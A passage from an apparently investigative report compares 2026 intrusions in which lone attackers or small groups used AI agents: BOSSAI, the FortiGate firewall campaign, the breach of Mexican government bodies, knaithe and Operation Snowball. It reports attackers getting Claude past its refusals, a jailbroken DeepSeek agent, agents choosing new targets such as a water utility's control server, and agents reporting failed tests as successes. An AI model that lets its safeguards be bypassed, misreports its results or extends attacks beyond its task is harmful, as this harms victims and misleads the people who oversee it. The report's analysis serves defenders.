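The timing suggests the same. Acronis wrote on 4 November that it had found and investigated the campaign "in recent weeks", so its 12 days of observation probably fell after the funeral operator's arrest on 2 September. If so, BOSSAI was still active after police had arrested its only publicly known customer. Its operator may have had other buyers or other plans for the data, or may not have heard about the arrest.

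### Where the official accounts differ

報新聞, citing the police, dates the searches to 10 and 12 November, while the bureau gives 12 and 13 November. The police say officers went out in batches, so the most likely explanation is that each agency listed the days its own people took part. The bureau also doesn't mention the radio dealer, who may have been the target of the earliest search.

The outlets also disagree about how many people the court detained. 報新聞 and 台灣大紀元's *駭客竊資售殯葬業者 兩駭客遭羈押* (2026) both report two, both alleged hackers. 詹 quotes the prosecutors' spokesperson as saying that the court approved three detentions, and names the funeral operator as the third detainee.

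These numbers are probably compatible. The police were reporting on the four people they arrested in November, who didn't include the funeral operator. Prosecutors may have asked the court to detain the operator, two of the alleged hackers and the radio dealer. If the court refused only in the dealer's case, three people were detained, two of them alleged hackers. Both outlets report that the third alleged hacker was released on bail of NT$137,000 (between US$4,000 and US$5,000).

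A more serious disagreement is whether the hackers got into the National Fire Agency's systems. The authorities allege that they did, but Acronis did not confirm it. The two accounts may differ partly because they count different things as the agency's systems. The Control Yuan describes a dispatch app that belongs to the agency's family of software but that Kaohsiung's fire department built and runs. An attacker could break into an app like that without going through the login portal that Acronis saw the agents try.

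The authorities also name Taoyuan's fire department as a victim. The agents scanned fire-department systems in five cities, which The Hacker News doesn't name, and Taoyuan may be one of them. If so, Acronis may have seen an early or unsuccessful attempt on a system that the hackers entered at another time.

### Can both accounts be right?

The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that one of the three men ran the agents and the other two did other work. Selling ambulance notices also involves finding customers, collecting money, renting machines and getting each notice to a phone within minutes. Acronis would then be right that one person operated BOSSAI, even if three people took part in the crime, as the investigators say.

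One of Acronis's own findings supports this. The researchers had the operator's files and conversations, but could only presume that he wanted money and said they couldn't tell whether he had any affiliation. If the bureau is right about the funeral trade, he had paying customers whom Acronis didn't recognise from those files, and it could have missed partners in the same way.

The bureau's wording fits a single attacker less well, because it calls all three men hackers and alleges that they set up BOSSAI together. The police also say all three had technical backgrounds. However, early press statements often describe suspects as a group before prosecutors have worked out who did what. A man with a technical background might also have built the service that delivered the notices without instructing an attacking agent.

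The three could instead have shared one account on the server, which would explain why Acronis saw one user. Friends who trust each other do share passwords. But the researchers compared a large amount of the operator's writing and were highly confident that it came from one person. Sharing would also make the pile of unread reports harder to explain. It remains possible, especially if one man did nearly all the typing and the others logged in occasionally.

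Or the other two may have been active when Acronis wasn't watching. The alleged attacks ran from April to November, and a partner could have helped build the platform in spring and left by autumn. He could also have worked from another of the operation's servers, which would account for the systems that only the Taiwanese authorities say the hackers entered. Either possibility would fit Acronis's description of what it saw, but would make "lone attacker" wrong for the campaign as a whole.

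The investigators could also be mistaken about one or more of the men. All three are suspects, and a court can detain someone during an investigation without finding him guilty. The third man's bail is only weak evidence that he played a minor role, because prosecutors release suspects for many other reasons.

On the present evidence, the attacker seems most likely to have been one technical operator with partners. This explanation does not require either side to be seriously wrong, and it fits both the copying and pasting and the alleged sales. It would make BOSSAI a fair example of one person directing many agents, but not of one person running a whole criminal business alone. Finding buyers and delivering the data may have required other people, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents did this work.

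### What an indictment or trial could settle

Radar Digital reported that the case was still under investigation on 17 November, and no indictment is known so far. Lagonsin's article of 18 November, published two days after the bureau announced the arrests, still describes a single operator and doesn't mention any suspects.

An indictment would have to set out what prosecutors think each man did. The seized computers and phones could show who logged in to BOSSAI's server, who paid for it and who received money from funeral businesses. Messages between the three would be especially useful. If two of them kept asking the third for results, he was probably the operator. Messages about whose turn it was to run the agents would point to a shared account. Prosecutors would also have to identify the systems the hackers entered and give dates, which anyone could compare with Acronis's 12 days.

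A trial may not explain the foreign targets. 報新聞 lists suspected offences under Taiwan's laws on telecommunications, computer misuse and personal data. The published allegations concern only emergency services, so prosecutors could win their case without mentioning a Thai university or a Mexican phone number. Radar Digital notes that Acronis's findings don't prove that the three suspects took part in every attack linked to BOSSAI, and that the authorities haven't said which suspect was responsible for what.

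The court may not need to decide how much the AI agents contributed, either. To convict someone of breaking into a computer, judges have to find that he was responsible for the break-in, but they could leave open whether he or a language model picked the tool that worked.

Taiwanese courts can detain a suspect for two months before indictment and extend that once, by another two months. Prosecutors must therefore indict the two detained men by about mid-March 2027 or release them.

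## What have lone attackers done in 2026 with commercial AI models?

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from many organisations and extort money from them. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude decided which data to take and analysed victims' finances to work out how much ransom to demand.

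BOSSAI's operator built his platform mostly with commercial models but used mostly abliterated ones to attack. Other attackers in 2026 got commercial models to help with their attacks. There is reasonable evidence that one of these attackers, who breached Mexican government bodies, worked alone, though that evidence has gaps. News reports often describe the others as lone hackers too, without reasonable evidence.

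### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, according to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. These devices control traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. Staff working from home often connect through them over an encrypted link called a VPN. Amazon's researchers describe the attacker as a Russian speaker with low to medium technical skill who probably wanted money.

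The attacker's tools searched the internet for the management pages of FortiGate firewalls and tried passwords that people commonly reuse. The firewalls didn't require a second login step, such as a code from a phone, so the attacker could get in by guessing a password, without exploiting a software flaw.

Each firewall's configuration file contained the layout of the internal network and working passwords, which the attacker used to connect over the VPN. At several organisations, they took over the system that manages every Windows account and copied all its credentials. In at least one case, the main administrator's password was either the same as one in the firewall's file or weak. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs do to stop victims from restoring their files. Amazon doesn't report any ransomware, so the campaign may have been discovered before that stage.

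The figure of 600 is for devices. The number of organisations must be lower, because Amazon found clusters of firewalls that seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a company that manages networks for others. Amazon says several organisations lost control of their internal networks but doesn't give a number.

Amazon says the attacker used at least two commercial AI providers but doesn't name them. The Hacker News (2026) names Claude and DeepSeek. One model wrote most of the tools and attack plans, and the attacker used the other when they got stuck inside a particular network. The plans listed steps in order, with time estimates and expected success rates. Once, the attacker submitted a complete map of a victim's internal network, including confirmed passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the systems they couldn't get into.

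The attacker's server also held many programs that a model had evidently written. Their comments just repeated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting the output than into reliability. The programs worked but failed in unusual cases. Amazon says that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

The attacker mostly failed against well-kept systems. They recorded in their notes that owners had already patched the software, closed the ports the attack needed or installed a version without the flaw. In their final assessment of one confirmed victim, they called the most important systems "well-protected". Amazon found that the models' commands were technically accurate, but that the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan or fix an exploit that didn't work. They usually moved on to an easier victim.

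The models made the attacker much more productive but not much more skilled. Guessing passwords on thousands of devices is an old technique that needs no AI once somebody has written the scripts. The attacker used the models to write the scripts, organise the stolen files and decide what to try next, which was enough as long as the next victim also had a weak password.

Amazon attributes the campaign to "a financially motivated individual or small group", and a Bloomberg article mentions a small group of hackers. A lone attacker may have run the campaign, but nobody has shown this.

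### CyberStrikeAI and the internet provider

Amazon shared the network address of one of the attacker's servers, and the internet-monitoring company Team Cymru looked it up. The company's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the server was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source penetration-testing platform that connects AI models to more than 100 security tools. Traffic records also show the server communicating with FortiGate devices.

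The attacker could have relied on CyberStrikeAI for part of the campaign or only tried it out. Team Cymru last saw the platform on that server on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended, and Amazon doesn't mention it in its account. The Hacker News concluded that the attacker had used it to carry out the attacks, which goes slightly beyond this evidence.

In December, *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) presented Microsoft's investigation of an attack on an unnamed internet provider that also involved CyberStrikeAI. The attacker got in through a web application on one of the provider's servers. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, they were querying subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised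 Three Peer Servers* (2026). Within 13 minutes, they had put web shells on three more servers. Those servers couldn't connect to the outside, so the attacker set up a relay through another server within minutes.

The defenders contained the attack after a few hours. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) quotes Microsoft's warning that the timings leave out any preparation. The attacker may have spent days studying the web application first, so hacking the internet provider may have taken much longer than the seven minutes between gaining a foothold and reaching the data.

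This attacker handled failure much better than the one in the FortiGate campaign. After a failed login or connection, the operation changed the account, the settings or the route and tried again. It also did several kinds of work at once, with one stream collecting data while another spread to new servers. BOSSAI's operator couldn't have kept up this pace because he or she copied results between agents by hand.

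The hacked servers were communicating with an address that hosted a CyberStrikeAI console, which ties the attack to that platform. Microsoft says this doesn't show how the operator and the AI divided the work, and it doesn't call the attack fully autonomous. Quick retries don't prove that an AI was making them, since a skilled person with good scripts can also retry quickly. The published accounts don't identify the model, so it may not have been a commercial one. The operator later replaced the console with a modified copy of ARTEX, a similar platform. Decipher cites an FBI alert that found Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, were the most common on attackers' copies of ARTEX, but that is weak evidence about what this operator ran earlier on CyberStrikeAI.

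Microsoft found seven more intrusions in which the attackers named their tasks and wrote their commands in similar ways, though shared software could explain this. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) lists the victims as a government organisation, a retailer, a telecoms and payments company, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a web-hosting company. Microsoft can't tie the seven intrusions to one operator or one campaign, so they can't be counted as one person's work.

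No one has established a link between the attack on the internet provider and the FortiGate campaign either. Both attackers had CyberStrikeAI on a server, but anyone could download it, and Team Cymru counted 21 addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February. The attackers also used different methods. The FortiGate attacker guessed firewall passwords around the world, while the other worked through the internet provider's web application. The security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in late September and discontinued it in November because attackers were misusing it.

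### The breach of Mexican government bodies

In the best-documented case, the attacker left files where others could find them. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the files while testing new ways to watch hackers online. They contained long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code &amp; ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises Gambit's full report, the attacker prepared in November 2025 and was active from late December to mid-February.

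Gambit counts nine victims. The table lists Gambit's findings, as reported by SOCRadar, alongside the responses Bloomberg collected in February. ThePrint republished Bloomberg's article as *Hacker uses Anthropic’s AI chatbot Claude* (2026).

| Body | What Gambit says the attacker took or reached | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs |
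| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter card records | Had identified no breach in recent months |
| Jalisco state | 50,000 patient records and 17,000 records of domestic violence victims | Denied a breach |
| Monterrey's water utility | About 8,500 procurement and bid records | Detected no intrusion in the second half of 2025 |
| Mexico City's civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No reply |
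| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records | No reply |
| Michoacán state | 2.28 million property records | No reply |
| Tamaulipas state | Control of its Windows account system | No reply |
| Mexico City's health department | An email server | None reported |

The largest totals exceed Mexico's population of about 130 million, but they are possible because tax records also cover companies and both databases probably include people who have died. In February, Gambit put the whole theft at 150 gigabytes. If that includes both of the largest collections, it averages about 360 bytes per record, enough for a name, a date and an identity number but not for a scanned certificate.

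The official denials are a more serious problem for Gambit's account. Three bodies say that they found no breach or that none happened, and the tax authority's denial deserves some weight because the authority searched its own logs. But the attacker sometimes tried to hide their tracks, and all three bodies responded before Gambit published its full findings in April. The water utility's statement doesn't conflict with Gambit's account, because it covers only 2025 and the attacker didn't get in until January 2026.

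Gambit had a commercial reason to publicise a dramatic case. It released its first findings on the day it publicly announced itself and its $61 million in funding. However, Dragos, an industrial security company, has also examined part of the evidence, at Gambit's request. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files from the attack on the water utility, most of them scripts written by AI, and supports Gambit's account of how the attacker used the models. Dragos worked from the attacker's files and did not check them against the victims' own records.

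#### How the attacker used Claude and GPT

SOCRadar reports that Claude Code generated around 75% of the commands run on victims' systems. Over 34 sessions, the attacker typed 1,088 prompts and Claude carried out 5,317 commands. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got around the refusals and was running commands on a live government server about 40 minutes later. Gambit's log from this stage shows Claude editing one attack script eight times in seven minutes. The FortiGate attacker could not make this kind of repair.

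The attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to study the networks they had already entered. A program collected data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and sent it to the model, which produced 2,597 reports on what each server did and which passwords it held. At five minutes per report, a person would have needed about 216 hours to read them all. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that GPT's output set the tasks for new Claude sessions. The attacker could therefore probably leave much of the reading to Claude, a solution that BOSSAI's operator seems not to have found.

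The attacker set the overall aim, apparently to collect as many government identities as possible, and Claude helped decide where to look. Gambit's chief strategy officer told Bloomberg that the attacker had asked Claude which other systems might hold such identities, which suggests that they hadn't planned some of the attacks in advance. The attacker also built a service that drew live data from the tax authority's systems and a tool that used real data to forge tax certificates. It isn't clear whether they sold or used any of this.

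The attack on the water utility is the clearest example of how far the model could go without detailed direction. The attacker had asked Claude to explore the office network. Claude found a server connected to the industrial equipment and identified it as a valuable target because it might lead to the water system's controls. According to Dragos, the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude then researched the server's manuals, drew up a list of likely passwords and ran an automated attack on the login page. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the controls.

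An agent in the BOSSAI campaign dropped a Honduran military system as a target because its task concerned Mexico. Claude's task at the water utility was broader and arguably included the control server. The operator's instructions may matter as much as the model, since an open-ended request gives an agent much more freedom to find targets that no person had in mind.

The utility also resisted the attack better than the other victims. SOCRadar credits the utility's up-to-date software and careful handling of passwords, which stopped the attacker from spreading through its network. Claude could rewrite a failed script in a minute, but, like the FortiGate attacker, it made little progress where the usual weaknesses were missing.

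#### Was it one person?

Check Point and SOCRadar describe a single operator, but neither explains how Gambit ruled out a partner. Dragos refers only to an unknown adversary. Bloomberg reports that Gambit hadn't tied the attack to any group and didn't believe a foreign government was behind it.

One person could have typed the 1,088 prompts, roughly 22 a day over about seven weeks, and still had plenty of time for other work. As with BOSSAI, that doesn't rule out a shared account or a partner who only sold the data. A single operator is the most likely explanation, but it is less certain than the prompt and command counts, which come directly from the attacker's files.

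Attacks on Mexican organisations continued after February. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated intrusions from April to June at a transport organisation, federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. It found that the attackers had set up a private chat page for working with commercial models. Unit 42 discusses Gambit's case alongside these attacks but doesn't say the same person was responsible. It refers to "attackers" without saying how many there were.

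### Mass scanning, a rented service and a gang

Check Point's digest gives two more examples of criminals using AI, but neither is clearly the work of a lone attacker. The first is Bissa Scanner, the credential-theft operation whose exposed server The DFIR Report described. Its scanning software checked millions of web addresses for a known flaw and broke into more than 900 systems. Two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running Claude models, helped the operator maintain the scanner and pick out the most valuable victims. Check Point doesn't state how many people were involved.

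Bissa's operator collected passwords and keys from the hacked systems, including keys to accounts with Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Check Point thinks attackers want these keys to use commercial models in somebody else's name. An investigator who traced an attack to such an account would find another victim instead of the attacker.

EvilTokens, the other example, is a service that criminals can rent. It tricks people into giving access to their Microsoft accounts, uses AI models to search thousands of their emails for payments and bank details, and drafts fraudulent messages in the victim's style. It uses two open-weight models through the hosting company Groq, and an OpenAI model for translation. A customer needs no knowledge of AI, so one person could commit this kind of fraud alone, though they would still rely on the people who run the service.

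Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic found that people in these campaigns often oversaw the work rather than doing it themselves. CyberScoop highlights a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits, and breaches by affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. All three show attackers handing work to Claude, but they seem to involve several people, so they don't count as lone attacks.

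CyberScoop also reports that Anthropic has concluded more broadly that AI has removed the skill advantage state-backed hackers once had over lone criminals. The FortiGate campaign is a fairly direct counterexample, because its attacker used commercial AI at every stage and still couldn't get past routine patching. But that campaign ended in February, models improved a good deal in the following months, and Anthropic sees far more misuse of Claude than outsiders do. The claim may be true of attackers who let an agent test and repair its own work, as the one in Mexico did, and much less true of those who ask for a plan and follow it themselves.

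CyberCartel is a group, but its attack system resembles BOSSAI. *CARLIY0S*, published in October by Straiker, which sells security for AI agents, describes a team that includes people who have targeted Latin American banks for more than a decade. The team operated behind a front company in Mexico, and its system used Claude, Grok and Kimi models against more than 400 banks and other financial institutions.

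The group gave four Claude-based agents separate roles. The agents were to weigh up ways of attacking and debate which target to choose, and one of them would make the final decision. At least by design, this is closer to a team of agents than BOSSAI was. Straiker also got a copy of the group's database of stolen credentials, which held 4,493 records. The records show that real thefts took place, but not how many of the 400 institutions the group broke into or whether the debates between agents led to better attacks.

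### Comparing the cases

| Case | People | Models | Targets | Confirmed breaches | What the humans did | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate | One or a small group | Claude and DeepSeek | Firewalls worldwide | Over 600 devices | Followed the models' plans and ran the tools | AWS |
| Internet provider | Unknown | Unknown | One company | One | Unclear | Maniath and Jasmin |
| Mexican government | Probably one | Claude and GPT-4.1 | At least nine bodies | Nine, of which three dispute it | Set the aim and prompted Claude | Gambit, through SOCRadar |
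| Bissa Scanner | Not stated | Claude | Millions of web addresses | Over 900 systems | Ran the scanner and used AI to improve it | Check Point Research |
| EvilTokens | A seller and customers | Llama and GPT-4o-mini | Microsoft accounts | No count | Sold or rented the service | Check Point Research |
| CyberCartel | A group | Claude, Grok and Kimi | Over 400 financial institutions | No count | Gave the models their roles | Straiker |

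The breach counts in this table are not comparable. A firewall entered with a guessed password counts as one breach, and so does the entire Mexican tax authority, where the attacker reached 305 servers. The two largest totals come from operations that repeated one simple method on a huge number of systems, using AI mainly to write or improve the tools. In Mexico, where Claude ran most of the commands itself, the attacker had far fewer victims but got much deeper into their systems.

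## What have lone attackers done in 2026 with openly released AI models?

Attackers can use an open-weight model without running it themselves. BOSSAI's operator ran abliterated models on machines he controlled, but a hacker known as knaithe or KnYuan used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own service. While knaithe used that service, DeepSeek had, at least in principle, the same control over the account as the maker of a commercial model would. But DeepSeek publishes its models' files, so knaithe could have switched to a private copy.

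knaithe's campaign and an intrusion called Operation Snowball are the closest parallels to BOSSAI among these cases. Two other attacks, exploit_agent and JADEPUFFER, made headlines for running without human help, but it is much less clear who was behind them or which models they used.

### knaithe's automated and manual attacks

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes knaithe as a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai, a city in southern China. Unit 42's investigation, published on 30 July, mentions no partner but doesn't explain how Unit 42 ruled one out. The investigation relies partly on knaithe's activity on GitHub, a code-sharing site. knaithe maintains a program there that collects reports of serious new software flaws from 17 sources, uses DeepSeek to pick out the exploitable ones and sends alerts over the messaging app Telegram.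 knaithe evidently knew a fair amount about software flaws and wasn't relying on AI for basic knowledge.

The attacking agent used DeepSeek's model through Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, and received instructions over Telegram. Unit 42 recovered the log of one session, on 7 May 2026, and found no instructions from the operator after the initial task.

The agent started with a flaw in a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 installations of the program online and identified one running a vulnerable version. The attack failed because it depended on settings that this installation didn't have. The agent gave up on this group of targets because it was so small, and looked for a bigger one.

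The agent compared ten families of software by number of installations, then searched GitHub for popular attack code. It chose a workflow-automation program with about 647,000 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. It sampled roughly 100 of the Chinese installations, contacted about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. But the attack also needed a web form that accepted files without a login, and all the forms the agent found required one. The log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 further systems without finding an open form.

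A careful human would probably have checked that requirement first. The agent seems to have noticed it only after choosing the program, counting the installations and contacting some of them. Still, without help, the agent dropped a difficult target and looked for an easier one, which the FortiGate attacker did by hand.

Unit 42 says the agent did targeting analysis in minutes that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand. That estimate of the manual work seems too high, because at five minutes per system, a person could check all 100 systems in the sample in about eight hours. An ordinary script could also do it in minutes. The agent's choice of which program to attack next was more unusual.

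Unit 42 also argues that the attacks failed narrowly, because they would have worked on systems with weaker settings. The agent never found such a system, but it looked at less than 1% of the installations in China. If one in a thousand of the Chinese installations had been vulnerable, there would have been about 25 of them, and a sample this small would most likely have missed them all.

All the confirmed break-ins came from attacks that knaithe ran separately with conventional scanning scripts. knaithe took data from three organisations through a flaw that made their remote-access devices leak memory contents, and ran commands on 11 servers running data-analysis software. Attempts on nine web servers and three VPN systems have no confirmed result. Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets across the automated and manual attacks, so about 3% of targets had a confirmed breach. The counts of targets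 and breaches could both be too low, because knaithe had deleted a file listing further targets.

AI may also have helped with the manual attacks. knaithe had given Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, full access to the folders used for developing exploits, and Unit 42 points out that those folders matched the successful campaigns. No conversations with Codex survive on the server, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell what it contributed, if anything. The agent working alone did not break into any systems, but the possible help from Codex makes the case weaker evidence that the human succeeded where AI failed.

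knaithe was careful in some ways, emptying exploit folders after use and turning off Codex's local record-keeping. The agent undid this. In response to a Telegram command, it started a file server in the operator's home folder instead of a separate one, which put knaithe's keys, target lists and session logs on the open internet. That is how Unit 42 found them.

### Operation Snowball

The operator of Operation Snowball left most of the hacking to an agent. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* that the agent spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecoms provider and 13 organisations hosted in its data centre and cloud. Malbear Labs, which published the research on 8 November, found the attacker's working directory during a routine search for open directories. The directory contained the agent's own reports and more than 70 session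 transcripts.

The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash in a custom framework. The operator had bypassed the model's safeguards, and Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

The operator sent short messages in Chinese. Some just told the agent to continue or stop. Others named a section of the network to attack, put three internal machines off limits, or followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Mascellino gives no reason for the ban, but the operator may have expected those three machines to set off an alarm. Malbear concludes that the operator delegated the intrusion and occasionally reviewed its progress.

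The agent got in through a flaw in the provider's phone-service software that it could exploit without a login. The software's maker fixed that flaw in August. The agent then used two much older flaws. One from 2020 gave it full control of a machine connected to several internal networks, and one from 2013 gave it a second foothold. With a flaw from 2013 still open on its internal network, the provider was an easier target than most of the systems the FortiGate attacker failed to break into.

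Even so, some defences worked. Security software blocked the agent's attempt to exploit a Linux flaw, and the agent changed its approach without asking the operator. It also wrote a replacement when a tool for relaying traffic through the network was blocked.

According to Malbear, the transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of credentials, private keys and a healthcare organisation's account data. The agent also reported much larger finds, including subscribers' billing records, about 80 backups from a system that monitored the provider's customers, and millions of patient records in a database that still had its default password. Mascellino notes that Malbear doesn't say whether it checked these claims with any victim, what the agent took, or whether the agent breached all 13 organisations.

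If the agent copied the patient records, that would be the most serious theft in any of these cases. But BOSSAI's agents sometimes recorded failed tests as successes, and this agent could have made the same mistake. Its transcripts are better evidence than its reports because they should also contain the servers' responses. It is safest to count only the telecoms provider's breach as confirmed and the healthcare organisation's as probable.

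Malbear thinks the operator is probably of Chinese origin and doesn't link the attack to a state. Its account refers to one operator throughout, but the evidence for a lone attacker is weaker than in the BOSSAI case. There, Acronis could check long conversations for a second person's writing habits, which a prompt as short as "Go on" doesn't reveal.

### exploit_agent

On 16 November, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) calls the system behind it exploit_agent. The system takes advantage of the delay between the release of a security update and its installation. Its agents compare a program's code before and after an update, infer which flaw the update fixes, then write and launch an attack, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully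 automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

Google doesn't say how many people were involved. It describes them as Russian speakers because of comments in the code, and names no group or state. One of these comments is an instruction to enter the keys for AI services in a settings file, not in a chat. That sounds like a note from an AI coding assistant to its user, so a model may have written much of exploit_agent, though this is a guess.

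The models are also unnamed. Otto reports that the system combined frontier models, the most capable ones, with others that the attackers hosted themselves. Most frontier models are commercial, so exploit_agent may have used a mixture like BOSSAI's, and it isn't a clear case of an attack with open models.

*Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that researchers found stolen data on an exposed server, but that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had breached. The data appeared to come from French websites in media, entertainment and education. The server also held separate scripts for guessing passwords and installing web shells, including one that deleted rival attackers' web shells. A person could have used those scripts, rather than the automated system, to steal some of the data. Google may have evidence that ties the thefts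 to the automated system, but the press accounts don't describe it.

An exploit written from a software update may also fail to work. According to Otto, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days of an October update that fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites. Most of them did nothing, and AI had probably written many of them. Google gives no comparable failure rate for exploit_agent.

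### JADEPUFFER

In July, the cloud security company Sysdig disclosed JADEPUFFER, an extortion campaign against neglected systems connected to the internet. Campus Technology's *Cybersecurity Researchers Identify First Fully Autonomous AI-Driven Ransomware Attack* (2026) reports Sysdig's view that none of the techniques was new or sophisticated, but that an AI agent had put together a complete extortion operation by itself.

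The best evidence that the attacker was an AI agent is how it recovered from a failure. CX Today's *First Fully Autonomous AI Ransomware Campaign Raises the Stakes for Enterprise Cybersecurity* reports that the attacker failed to create an administrator account on a server, identified the likely cause, rewrote the code and succeeded 31 seconds after the failure. A script can retry faster, but it can't normally work out why it failed, and a person would struggle to find the cause and write new code in half a minute. The attack code also contained explanations for targeting particular databases and passwords, which is typical of code written by a model.

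This evidence is enough to show that a model wrote and corrected the code during the attack. It reveals little about how many people were behind the campaign, or whether somebody was watching and ready to step in. Campus Technology reports that TechCrunch stressed a human had done the initial setup. It is also unclear which model the agent used and how many organisations it hit, so JADEPUFFER can't show what a lone attacker achieves with an open model either.

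### The July attack on Taiwan's government

The suspects in the July attack on Taiwan's government are hackers linked to China, not a lone criminal. Dream, the security company that reported the attack, says up to eight agents took part in the four-day operation. It based its account on an online archive of nearly 1,400 files, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

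The hackers used open models with two open-source frameworks, OpenClaw and Hermes. Hermes was also knaithe's choice. They added research sessions in which the system searched for techniques suited to the Taiwanese government's systems. The system then went beyond its first targets and scanned government IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency, a government email system and at least seven energy companies. Dream describes these as scans, so they don't count as additional breaches.

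With the same framework, one attacker's agent got into nothing, while another group's agents got into 85 accounts. The targets were different, and the models may have been too, but Dream also points out that a system this effective takes careful adjustment to the task, to how the agents coordinate and to how they make decisions. For instance, the group's system revised its estimate of which routes were most promising as results came in. Anyone can download Hermes, but few people could make those adjustments, and a team with time and money is more likely to manage it than one person working alone.

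### The dispute over the word "autonomous"

Dream called the Taiwanese attack "near-autonomous" and said the system could adapt during the operation without human intervention. Some press reports called the attack fully autonomous. Security professionals wouldn't go that far, and Dream's own remarks about careful adjustment support them. Dream and these critics seem to agree more with each other than with the press reports.

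Much of the disagreement over whether these attacks are autonomous is about whether setting up an attack counts as taking part in it. If it does, no attack is autonomous, since somebody always has to build or install the system and start it. Otherwise the term is too broad, because it also covers computer worms, which have spread from machine to machine without human help or AI since the 1980s. AI agents differ from worms in that they choose steps their makers didn't write down, as JADEPUFFER's did when it corrected its own code.

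A more informative question is what the humans did after the start. In Operation Snowball they set limits and reviewed results. In knaithe's session of 7 May they apparently did nothing, which makes it one of the better-documented examples of an agent attacking by itself. That attack failed, and calling an attack "autonomous" tends to obscure the possibility that it is bad at breaking into things.

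The absence of further instructions is also hard to prove. Unit 42 says only that it couldn't recover any more input from knaithe. Changes an operator made to the agent's settings might not appear in a session log.

Which attack counts as the first autonomous one depends on the definition. In September, eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reported that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack from start to finish, although Sysdig's account of JADEPUFFER had been public for about two months. Google may have been speaking only of attacks it had investigated itself, or it may have a stricter test. Its November claim, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, covers finding flaws as well as exploiting them, whereas JADEPUFFER used familiar techniques. Both companies can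 therefore claim a "first", and because both sell security services, each has a reason to choose a definition that lets it do so.

### How the human roles compare with BOSSAI's

| Case | People | Models | What the humans did | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | One operator, perhaps with partners | Mostly abliterated ones for attacks | Chose countries and kinds of target, carried reports between agents | Six breaches |
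| knaithe, automated | Probably one | DeepSeek | Gave the agent a task | None |
| knaithe, manual | Probably one | Possibly Codex | Chose targets and ran the attacks | Data from three organisations, commands run on 11 servers |
| Operation Snowball | One operator mentioned | DeepSeek Flash | Chose part of the network, set limits, reviewed progress | The telecoms provider, probably one hosted organisation |
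| exploit_agent | Unknown | Unnamed, some self-hosted | Set it up; nothing during the attack, according to Google | Stolen data, no count of victims |
| JADEPUFFER | Unknown | Unclear | Did the initial setup | Extortion attack, number of victims unclear |
| Taiwan's government | Suspected Chinese hackers | Open models | Built and adjusted the system | 85 accounts, over 2,500 staff records |

BOSSAI's operator did far more routine work than Operation Snowball's. He read long reports and pasted them from one agent to another, while Snowball's operator could send a two-word message and leave. The kind of attack may explain this difference as much as the software does. Inside one provider's network, the next step after each stolen password is obvious, so the agent can keep going for days. BOSSAI's agents worked on hundreds of unrelated targets, and a person had to decide which of their findings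 deserved attention.

The two operators also supervised their agents differently. BOSSAI's operator told his agents not to bother him, and one of them dropped a Honduran military system as a target without asking. Operation Snowball's operator checked in, looked at the agent's list of weaknesses and could have redirected it if it had dropped something valuable. Checking in took very little typing, so BOSSAI's operator could probably have done the same if he hadn't been so busy copying.

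knaithe divided the work almost the opposite way from BOSSAI's operator, who left the attacking to his agents. knaithe gave the agent a broad search through Chinese systems, where no particular victim mattered, and personally spent several days on a government body in Malaysia, adjusting the attack and hiding where it came from. An operator with knaithe's skills can afford to keep the most valuable target for themselves. Someone with less skill would have to leave it to the agent.

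## How much further can one person reach with AI agents?

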